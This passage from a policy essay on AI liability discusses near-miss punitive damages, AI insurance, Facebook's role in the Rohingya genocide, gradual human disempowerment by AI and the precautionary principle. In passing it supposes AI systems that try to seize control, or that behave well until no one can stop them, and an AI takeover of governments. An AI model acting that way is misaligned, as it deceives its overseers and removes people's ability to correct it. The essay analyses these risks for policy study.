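S is one victim's punitive damages, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is all the smaller, payable harm that the company should have expected its system to cause. EP and EA are elasticities, which measure how closely a small harm is linked to the large risk. EP is the elasticity for this victim's injury, and EA is the average for all the payable harms. An elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the small harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%.

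Suppose a medical AI system is expected to cause $10 million of harm by deceiving patients and another $10 million by misreading prescriptions. The elasticity is 1 for deception and 0.2 for misreading, so the average is 0.6. If N is $2 billion, deception accounts for about $1.67 billion of the punitive damages and misreading for about $0.33 billion. A dollar of harm from deception therefore costs the company five times as much in punitive damages as one from misreading. The total is still $2 billion, but the company now has more reason to reduce deception, the kind of failure that could end in catastrophe.

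Weil's drug-trial figures don't account for the probability of the incident. Dividing the $2 billion among the patients actually harmed charges the company for the whole risk only if some such incident was certain to happen. If the chance was one in ten, the company would expect to pay $200 million. The formula avoids this problem because CT is expected harm, so the damages grow as the near miss becomes less likely.

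### When the near miss is unlikely

This correction can produce damages that a company could not pay. The company in the earlier example is worth $100 billion, and its work carries a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $10 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, damages of $100 billion make the company bear the whole risk. If the chance is 2%, the damages would have to be $500 billion.

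| Chance of a near miss | Damages needed | Company's expected payment | Share of the risk it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| 2% | $500 billion | $2 billion | 20% |
| 0.1% | $10 trillion | $100 million | 1% |

At 2%, the company still bears 20 times as much of the risk as it would if courts waited for the disaster. Insurance would not cover the rest. A $10 billion policy would increase what this company can pay by only a tenth, and California and New York don't allow insurers to cover punitive damages.

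Weil concedes that his plan works badly for catastrophes that give almost no warning, which belong in the bottom row. He expects some dangerous systems to be discovered early, because their goals are limited to a narrow task or because they try to seize control and fail. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a possible example. He also points out that the plan can work without a near miss, as long as developers think one is likely and expect to pay for it. But a developer has little reason to fear these damages if it expects a dangerous model to behave well until no one can stop it. Weil would use other policies for such risks.

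### Fewer incidents, or fewer that anyone hears about

Developers might also learn to prevent the small incidents without reducing the large risk. Weil calls this "a failure mode I'm worried about", and he relies mainly on elasticity to guard against it. If a precaution reduces small harms but leaves N unchanged, the developer still owes the same expected amount under the formula, unless the precaution eliminates the small harms.

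That protection also depends on the company being able to pay. Suppose the $100 billion company reduces the chance of a near miss from 10% to 2% but leaves the chance of disaster unchanged. The damages should rise to $500 billion, but the company can pay only $100 billion. Its expected payment falls from $10 billion to $2 billion, so it saves $8 billion by making the warning less likely.

Hiding an incident could be cheaper still, because a company facing $100 billion in damages would have little reason to fear California's $1 million fine for failing to report. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes a similar problem in cyber insurance. Lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. Trout, who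 works for a company that insures AI risks, thinks only disclosure laws and clearer liability can fix this. Weil's plan would probably need a strong reporting law too, and it would still miss incidents that hurt nobody, because a lawsuit requires someone who was harmed.

### What juries and the Constitution allow

The punitive damages depend heavily on N, which nobody can observe. If the jury in the drug-trial case put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by far more than a factor of ten.

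Weil replies that regulators face the same problem when they decide how strict a rule should be, and that they have less information than a jury, which knows how the system failed. The jury would hear competing experts and estimate the risk that a reasonable developer should have foreseen. Tests of the model could help the jury estimate whether it was capable of causing a particular disaster and how likely it was to try. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a fixed formula instead, in which damages rise with the number of warning signs on a checklist that an incident meets. Weil finds the checklist arbitrary, though he would accept a better formula written into a statute.

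He also argues that individual juries can be wrong as long as they are right on average. This holds for a company that can pay any award, but not for one that can't pay the larger awards in full. Suppose the right award against the $100 billion company is $100 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $50 billion or $150 billion. The average award is correct, but the company can pay at most $100 billion, so its expected payment is only $75 billion.

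The legal obstacles are probably harder to overcome. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil wants them even where the developer was careful. The Supreme Court has also limited the size of awards under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be valid. Weil's drug-trial award is 200 times the compensation. If it were nine times, the patients would share $90 million instead of $2 billion.

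An older case, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), gives him some support. The Supreme Court upheld a $10 million award over a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But that defendant had acted in bad faith. Weil doesn't expect judges to drop the malice requirement themselves, but state legislatures could. He thinks a statute that warned developers in advance might satisfy the Court's concern about fair notice, though the Court hasn't yet decided such a case.

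### The state as insurer

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers before anything goes wrong, which would avoid these problems. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to buy insurance from the government and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts would estimate how likely they are in a regular survey.

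Developers would take part in the survey because they know the most about their own models, but they would want to understate the danger. To counter this, Trout proposes a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the other experts will answer. Experts earn money if their answer proves more common than the group predicted. If the experts predict that 10% of them will put the chance of a disaster above 1%, and 25% do, those 25% are paid well for that answer. In theory, an expert who believes that most of the others are honest does best by answering honestly. The agency could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

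For the $100 billion company, a fee equal to the whole expected harm would be $10 billion. That is a huge price for one training run, but the company can pay it, which is a large advantage over damages of $500 billion. The amount also doesn't depend on whether the disaster would give any warning. Trout also thinks a developer can see more clearly what to fix from a known fee than from the prospect of a punitive award, which a company might prefer to hire lawyers to fight.

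The survey can reward experts for honesty, but it can't ensure that they are right. Weil's case against a tax on AI also applies here. A carbon tax works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. If the fee depended mainly on computing power, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. Trout wants fees that fall when a developer reduces its risk, which would require the experts to know what that developer had done. As he acknowledges, neither the company nor the government could pay in the case of human extinction. The fee would then be a tax on risk that provided no real insurance.

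### The Price-Anderson Act

Since 1957, the US Price-Anderson Act has split the cost of nuclear accidents between the industry and the government. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how the Act divides this cost into three layers. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million. The owners of all the country's reactors together cover about the next $13 billion, whichever reactor failed. The government is responsible for the rest, and Congress would decide how to compensate the victims.

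The second layer gives each owner a reason to monitor the others. Insurers have monitored all the owners too, and Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes regular inspections by the insurers' own engineers. In one case, a power company's two top executives were dismissed after the industry's inspection body told the company's board and the federal regulator that the executives had ignored warnings. Insurers also estimated the risk of a serious incident fairly well. In the 1970s they expected one about every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which Trout says was the right order of magnitude, while a government report of the time estimated one every 20,000 years.

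The government set its own fees much more crudely. It multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an owner could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely. The scheme has earned the government a little money, but that doesn't prove the fee was right, because no American accident has reached the third layer.

The cap on nuclear liability is the main reason for caution. It kept insurance affordable and helped the industry grow, but reactor owners do not pay for damage above about $13.5 billion. Weil thinks this is tolerable for reactors because engineers know how to make them safe and regulators can require them to do so. Nobody can yet write equivalent safety rules for frontier AI, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves.

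Trout would also cap AI developers' liability. He argues that bankruptcy already does this in practice, so a higher legal cap with compulsory insurance would be an improvement. His plan would apply to actual catastrophes and to events that "easily could have caused" one. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. But even if the $100 billion company could buy enough insurance to reach that cap, it would bear only 2% of the risk of a $10 trillion disaster, compared with 1% without insurance. For harm on that scale, either cap leaves most of the risk with everyone else, and the case for Trout's government fee or for direct regulation is much stronger.

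### Insurers and lawmakers since 2025

Insurers have mostly moved away from AI risks. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from ordinary business policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. A few specialists sell AI cover, but their limits reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer.

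The largest developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI might have as much as $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though sources disputed the figure. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement, partly from its own funds. A year later, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

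If a law required $10 billion of cover in this market, a developer without that much spare capital could not deploy its model. Weil would accept that outcome if the model were that dangerous. But insurers may refuse cover because they lack information, and the law would then stop safe models too. A very rich company could avoid the problem by setting up a subsidiary to insure itself. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, would forbid this because the subsidiary is not independent enough to restrain its owner. He prefers a mutual, an insurer that AI companies would own together. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a government backstop similar to Price-Anderson and introduce it in stages. CSIS also proposes a national database of AI incidents that insurers could use to set prices.

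Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if the cost of insuring them rises by more than the extra safety is worth. This objection is stronger for everyday injuries than for catastrophes, which hardly anyone can insure against under any liability rule.

Lawmakers have moved both toward and away from holding AI developers liable for harm. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have clarified developers' liability for some catastrophic harms, but its successor, SB 53, relies on disclosure and fines. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025 to shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed enough about their models. Three months later, Durbin and Senator Josh Hawley proposed to let people sue over AI systems as defective products. The European Commission announced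 in February 2025 that it was dropping a planned directive on AI liability. A broader EU directive, which treats software as a product, applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. It requires compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so a developer would owe nothing if its model nearly caused a disaster but harmed nobody.

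## Facebook in Myanmar: a platform harm that could not be undone

In 2017 Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in the west of the country, and drove hundreds of thousands more into Bangladesh. Hatred of the Rohingya had spread on Facebook for years beforehand. Survivors have won no compensation from the company, whereas Weil would make companies pay even for disasters that nearly happened. The Myanmar case is hard to reconcile with the idea that platform harms are small for most people and can be put right later.

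### From the first phones to the violence of 2017

Around 2010, only about 1% of people in Myanmar had phones, according to GZERO Media's *Digital Incitement*. Military rule then loosened, foreign phone companies arrived and the price of a SIM card fell sharply. Facebook entered the country in 2011. *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (Nelson, 2026), a US appeals court opinion, recounts survivors' allegation that the company arranged for phones to come with its app already installed. For many people, Facebook was the internet. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018) reported about 20 million Facebook users in a country of 50 million.

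People in Myanmar saw the danger early. In July 2014 a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. The next year David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, warned staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could play the part in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

In mid-2014, Facebook had only one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin, according to Amnesty International's 2022 report *The Social Atrocity*. The company said it hired "dozens" more in mid-2018, but it has never disclosed how many moderators it had during the violence.

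*The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) says that a first army operation forced about 87,000 Rohingya to flee between October 2016 and February 2017. On August 25, 2017, Rohingya insurgents attacked police and army posts, and the army began a much larger campaign. Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar critical hearings in Rohingya genocide case* (2026) describes massacres, rape and arson. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. It reported that nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh by August 2018, and that attacks had partly or wholly destroyed at least 392 villages.

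On August 27, 2018, the day the mission presented its main findings, Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages linked to the army, including those of its commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. Almost 12 million people had followed them. Facebook removed more in October. In November, Facebook policy manager Warofka (2018) acknowledged in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* that before that year "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using the platform to incite offline violence.

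### What investigators established about cause

In March 2018 the UN mission said social media had played a "determining" role in the violence, as TIME's *U.N. Fact Finders Say Facebook Played a ‘Determining’ Role in Violence* reported. Its written findings in August were more cautious. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) quotes the mission's view that Facebook had been a "useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate". The investigators had interviewed 875 victims and witnesses and studied satellite images. This gave them good evidence of what the army did but little evidence of why each attacker took part. Amnesty International quotes their resulting request for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence.

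Facebook commissioned a review from BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy. According to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), Facebook funded the review and BSR kept editorial control. BSR concluded that Facebook had done too little before 2018, and since the company agreed, hardly anyone now disputes it. But BSR judged Facebook against the UN's human rights principles for business and did not measure the platform's effect on the killing. BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) also stresses conditions outside the company's control, such as users' inexperience with online information and the weak rule of law. News outlets reported the review as a confession, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) found its conclusions much milder.

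Amnesty International went furthest, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified" content inciting violence and that the company knew or should have known this. Its evidence included internal documents leaked by a former employee, Frances Haugen. One of them, from 2020, concerned a video of Wirathu, a monk notorious for anti-Muslim speeches. More than 70% of the video's views came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had been watching something else. This is direct evidence of amplification, but it dates from three years after the killings. Amnesty wrote that the algorithms had substantially increased "the risk of an outbreak of mass violence" and that Meta had "contributed" to the harm, which in human rights law a company can do even if the harm would have happened anyway.

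On November 19, 2026, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. The judges examined a network of 43 Facebook pages run by the army or linked to it. According to Solomon, 36 of the pages carried more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech between July and December 2017, or over 50 a day. The court found that this campaign had helped create "an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence" and counted it as part of the evidence that the army intended genocide. But the court rejected, by 14 votes to one, the claim that the posts were themselves direct incitement to genocide.

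Even the finding of intent was close. EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) explains that the six dissenters thought the evidence, mainly from UN investigators, did not rule out other explanations. No judge had to decide what Facebook had caused, because the court has no jurisdiction over companies.

There is little doubt that Facebook helped spread hatred of the Rohingya and that its managers had been warned, but nobody has shown how many people would have died without Facebook. Discrimination against the Rohingya began decades before Facebook existed, and the army had its own television station. Soldiers who burned villages under orders would probably have obeyed even if they had never read a post. Facebook more plausibly made a difference by drawing civilians into the attacks and by convincing the generals that the public would approve.

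The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated an effect of this kind in Rwanda. He compared villages that could receive the radio station inciting the 1994 genocide with villages where hills blocked the signal, and attributed about 10% of participation in the violence to the broadcasts. A similar study of Myanmar would need Facebook's records of who saw which posts.

### Reports, statistics and lawsuits

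Notice-and-takedown works only if users can report a post and reviewers can read it. The survivors allege that people could post on Facebook in Burmese but could report posts only through an English interface.

The UN mission reported one post to Facebook four times. The post called a human rights defender a traitor, and commenters demanded his death. Each time, Facebook answered that the post didn't break its rules. Facebook removed it several weeks later, after the mission had turned to a contact inside the company, but copies were still circulating months afterwards.

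Warnings could be slow to reach Facebook even when they came from people it knew. In September 2017, Buddhists received chain messages on Facebook Messenger saying that Muslims were about to attack them, and Muslims received messages saying the reverse. Local groups emailed the company, and later complained that their warning had taken more than four days to reach it and that Facebook had been relying on them to detect such messages.

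In its first moderation figures for Myanmar, Facebook (2018) reported acting on about 64,000 pieces of content in the third quarter of that year. It said it had found 63% of the hate speech it acted on before anyone complained, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. The improvement was probably real, since the company had hired Burmese speakers and built software to find such posts. But in the last months of 2017, just after the worst killing, Facebook had relied on complaints to find 87% of the hate speech it acted on. The figures also leave out how much hate speech stayed up, and the mission regretted that Facebook could not give it such data for Myanmar.

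Removing the army's pages had an immediate effect, but it came a year late and took evidence out of public view. Facebook said it was preserving the data for investigators. Gambia, which brought the ICJ case, asked an American court for the deleted material. One judge ordered Facebook to hand it over, but another reversed the order in December 2021.

That same month, Rohingya survivors sued Meta in California for at least $150 billion. They argued that Facebook was a defective product because it rewarded and promoted hateful posts. A federal court dismissed the case because the survivors had sued too late. On April 28, 2026, the appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason, Section 230, which protects publishing. Under the court's earlier rulings, choosing which posts to show a user is part of publishing. Nelson notes that in 2025 the same court had allowed a claim against Twitter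 over its reporting tools. But the survivors' lawyers had barely mentioned the English-only interface in their appeal, so the court treated that argument as abandoned.

All three judges thought the court's own precedents had stretched Section 230 too far, and two urged the full court to reconsider them. The law professor Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, saw the facts as a straightforward case for immunity. Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* that the survivors asked the full court to rehear the case and that Meta opposed the request in June. The ruling probably still stands. On November 3, the Ninth Circuit cited it in *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026) without mentioning any later change. In that sex-trafficking case, the court again threw out a claim based on recommendation algorithms.

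Meta could pay damages on this scale, since $150 billion is less than its 2025 revenue. Damages failed to deter the company because it was unlikely ever to owe them, and no award is large enough to deter when the chance of having to pay is close to zero.

Section 230 does not bind courts outside the United States. In 2021, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian professor, after Facebook posts had attacked him. His son is suing Meta in Kenya, where a court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case.

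The ICJ ordered Myanmar to pay compensation, let the refugees return safely, and prosecute those responsible. According to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026), the court cannot enforce these orders and can only report a refusal to the UN Security Council.

### Who can still correct the mistake

About 1.2 million Rohingya now live in Bangladesh, mostly in crowded camps. Money and a safe return could restore part of what they lost, but the deaths are as irreversible as any that AI could cause. Other losses are also permanent, including the years of schooling that children in the camps have missed. Amnesty International found that donors had supplied only 1.6% of the $70.5 million needed for Rohingya education in 2022. Refugee groups had asked Meta for $1 million towards that education, and the company refused.

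Facebook itself, however, remained easy to change. Its staff could delete the commander-in-chief's pages and hire people who read Burmese. When the army seized power in February 2021, Facebook banned it within weeks. Investigators could reconstruct what had happened, and legislators in other countries could take it into account when writing laws.

A harm can therefore be irreversible for its victims while other people can still find out what went wrong and prevent it from happening again. Some harms would also take away that ability, by killing the people who would use it or by giving someone enough control to stop them. For example, if an AI system took over the world's governments, nobody would be able to act on what they had learned.

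The number of deaths does not determine whether people can still correct what went wrong. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be about a thousand times as deadly as the army's campaign, but most countries could probably still investigate it and change their laws. A takeover might kill very few people and leave no one able to reverse it.

It also matters who keeps the ability to correct the harm. The Rohingya had little power to correct anything even before 2017, because Myanmar had denied most of them citizenship under a 1982 law. The generals responsible for the campaign against them later took over the whole government. Correction came from people outside Myanmar, including UN investigators, foreign journalists, the Gambian government and Facebook staff in California. A catastrophe that reached every country would leave no outsiders to step in.

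It was still unreasonable to wait for the killing before acting. At $50,000 a year each, 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers would have cost Facebook $5 million, about 0.01% of its 2017 revenue. If a year of their work had prevented just 100 of 10,000 deaths, it would have cost $50,000 per life saved. Even without knowing Facebook's exact share of the blame, a government could have justified requiring platforms to have enough reviewers before expanding into a new language, and it could have relaxed the rule if it proved too strict.

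Such a rule might have made speakers of smaller languages wait years for a service that many people valued. Even with it, reviewers could have removed the army's pages only if their managers were willing to confront a government.

Other societies have had nine years to learn from Myanmar, with mixed results. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) reports that the kind of hate speech that preceded the 2017 violence is surging in Southeast Asian countries where Rohingya refugees live, while social media companies have cut back on moderation. The EU has made risk assessments compulsory for the largest platforms, but they cover only risks to people in the EU.

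## Gradual disempowerment: an AI harm that would build up slowly

After the killings in Myanmar, people in other countries could still investigate Facebook, sue it and write new laws. Some researchers argue that AI could gradually take this power to correct mistakes away from people everywhere, without an attack, accident or other event that an investigator could date. If they are right, one of the worst AI harms would build up much as the diffuse harms of social media do.

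### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause one. Decisive risk is the risk of one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

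Her example of accumulative risk is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it hard to know what is true, criminals hack household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust official information. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

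In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power in a blackout, and most had it back within a few days. The attack in Kasirzadeh's scenario is much larger, but recovery is so hard because of the damage done before it. A law based on the deaths or dollar losses from a single incident would cover the attack, but by then it would be too late to repair that damage.

One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild.

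### Why institutions might stop serving people

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how AI could lead to an existential catastrophe without a sudden final event. Their argument starts with why institutions serve people. Kulveit writes in an essay, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, that they do so mostly because people are extremely useful to them. If AI makes people less useful, institutions will have less reason to serve them.

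Companies pay wages because they need workers, and people influence what companies make by spending those wages. Wages make up more than half of national income in most rich countries. If AI does the work more cheaply, more of that income goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies have less reason to make what everyone else wants.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. A government that treats them badly enough risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse orders. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines do most of the administration and policing, a government can ignore its citizens at less risk. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this situation to that of states that live on oil revenue, and argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The paper claims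 that most people in Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, which is wrong, but Saudi citizens do have little say over their government. Norway is a partial counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though its economy still needs workers.

Culture has had a similar check, because ideas that left a group unable to feed or defend itself tended to disappear along with the group. Once AI systems produce most writing, images and conversation, and the economy no longer needs people, ideas that are bad for people could spread more easily.

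Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone intending it. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does better will lose business to one that doesn't, and each replacement may look like an improvement. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) thinks today's AI agents are too unreliable to take over suddenly. He expects most routes to reliable AI to involve rebuilding human work around it, which worries him more than a rebellion. A hospital that had rebuilt its work around AI couldn't simply switch it off, because its staff would have to relearn the old way of working.

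### Why the whole may be harder to reverse than its parts

Each of these changes looks reversible on its own, but the repairs depend on one another. A company can rehire people, a government can tax AI and share out the money, and readers can choose books by human authors. But large-scale rehiring would probably need a law, which requires a government that responds to voters. Voters, in turn, need reliable information and some way to put pressure on politicians between elections, such as a strike.

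Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 10% chance of becoming unresponsive to people, and people can use any one that still responds to repair the others. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. But here the failures share a cause, AI that outperforms people, so the chance could be close to 10%.

Skills are one part of this that researchers have tried to model. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, cite a study of experienced endoscopists who used an AI assistant for 12 weeks. When they then worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 21% lower. The model describes such losses with this equation:

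dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks they hand to AI. The first term is learning, which depends on practice and existing skill and has a rate set by α. The second is forgetting, which grows with delegation and has a rate set by β. In the simulations, average skill stayed above 0.8 as long as the AI was less than 80% as capable as a fully skilled person. When the AI was 90% as capable, average skill fell to 0.16. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI preserved much more skill.

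The exact threshold is doubtful, because Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate for each profession from a single measurement. The equation also implies that lost skill could return, though slowly. If everyone stopped delegating, skill would take about four times as long to reach a half from zero as from a quarter. Getting everyone to stop would be harder than regaining the skill, because anyone who stopped alone would do worse work than their competitors until their skill returned.

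### A harm that is both diffuse and irreversible

Like platform harm, gradual disempowerment would come from a huge number of small contributions, most of them harmless or useful in isolation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that users might adopt false beliefs or hand over moral judgments and personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 10,000 cases a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

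Users rated the conversations with moderate or severe problems higher than average. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings could make the problem worse, much as platforms promoted harmful posts because those posts held people's attention. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kinds of users who gave feedback may have changed.

Sharma and colleagues include two Anthropic employees and two people who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper. They measured effects on individuals and don't claim to have measured a society's loss of influence. A society can lose influence without those individual effects, since a well-informed citizen who makes all their own decisions may still have no influence over a government that doesn't need them.

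It would also be hard to identify who was responsible. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) argues that as AI makes more decisions, it becomes harder to trace an outcome back to a person. The paper also shows how tiny risks add up. If each decision independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance that at least one of a billion decisions would do so is about 63%. A court that examined any one of those decisions would probably not find it negligent.

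When evidence about social media harms finally arrived, legislatures, courts and journalists could still act on it. The main difference with gradual disempowerment is that it would weaken those institutions while the evidence was accumulating.

### Which tools would detect it

California's SB 53 covers only catastrophes that happen in a single incident, so gradual disempowerment would not meet its definition however far it went. Deadlines for reporting incidents would not help either, because there would be no incident to report. Lawsuits require someone with a specific injury, and so do the near-miss damages that Weil proposes.

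The yearly risk assessments under the EU's Digital Services Act come closer, because they cover elections and public debate even when nothing dramatic has happened. But each company assesses only its own service, and gradual disempowerment would come from all of them together. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of regulators that would each monitor one sector and share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), much of the work would have to happen after AI is released, and would involve managing how society adopts it and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

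Regulators would also need ways to measure gradual disempowerment. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture. It would track how much culture people still produce, how much they influence what others see, how much time they spend with one another instead of with AI, and whether AI-made culture is as varied as human culture. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests tracking such changes over many years in armed forces, where people might otherwise not notice they were losing control until they had already given up their authority.

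A falling index would not be enough to show that people had lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it. A more useful test would therefore be whether people can still overrule AI systems. *Memetic Capture* counts human oversight as meaningful only if someone has the authority to override the system and does so often enough. But a fixed quota of overrides could lead officials to reject good advice just to meet it. A government department could instead try to work without AI for a week, as hospitals test their backup generators, and publish what it could no longer do.

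Officials may not prioritise gradual disempowerment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions that favour highly visible problems will neglect slow ones, and will come to treat human deliberation as a burdensome delay.

### Resistance, ownership and time

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include the feedback that worsens disempowerment but omit the feedback that could stop it. People who lose jobs or status organise, vote and strike. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Europe, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, so disempowerment seems unlikely to proceed uniformly worldwide.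 Gradual disempowerment has already reached the national news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

This is a good reason to doubt that society would stay passive. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that leverage. Resistance is therefore likely to work better early, when the harm is harder to prove. Jedlička concedes that past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee another, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades.

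*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* raises a different objection, based on ownership. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies and the computers. They could live on the income from these, governments could tax it, and consumers with money would still influence culture. The essay acknowledges that power could become concentrated in a few hands, but argues that the heads of leading governments and AI companies would be unlikely to let themselves lose control if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. It estimates that the disempowerment of everyone, with AI that does what its developers intend, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

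David Duvenaud, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, doubts that ownership protects people that well. In Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview, Duvenaud points out that the English aristocracy had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He told 80,000 Hours that people who lived on a state income would have to keep lobbying the government for their share. But the aristocrats lost ground to other people, so their decline doesn't show that everyone could lose control to machines. The objection is persuasive about the few people at the top, but it offers little reassurance to everyone else, who could be just as unable to reverse what had happened.

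The endpoint of gradual disempowerment remains speculative. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles. This shift is consistent with the early stages of disempowerment, but also with ordinary automation.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* adds that a slow harm leaves time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help. Whether there is enough time depends on how quickly people lose influence and how quickly they respond. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and the EU's rules for the largest platforms took effect 17 years later, in 2023. If people lost 5% of their remaining influence each year for that long, they would have about 42% of what they started with. If they lost 15% a year, they would have about 6%.

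## When irreversibility justifies precaution

If a society waits for proof that people are losing influence, people may have too little influence left to respond by the time the proof arrives. The usual argument for acting earlier is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that spread from West German environmental policy in the 1970s into international treaties. In the best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" agreed not to postpone cost-effective measures because they lacked full scientific certainty.

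*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) describes versions of the precautionary principle that demand much more. A 1998 statement by scientists, lawyers and environmental activists leaves out cost, covers harms that are neither serious nor irreversible, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The strictest version would forbid a risky activity until science shows that the damage will not occur, which is more certainty than any criminal court requires.

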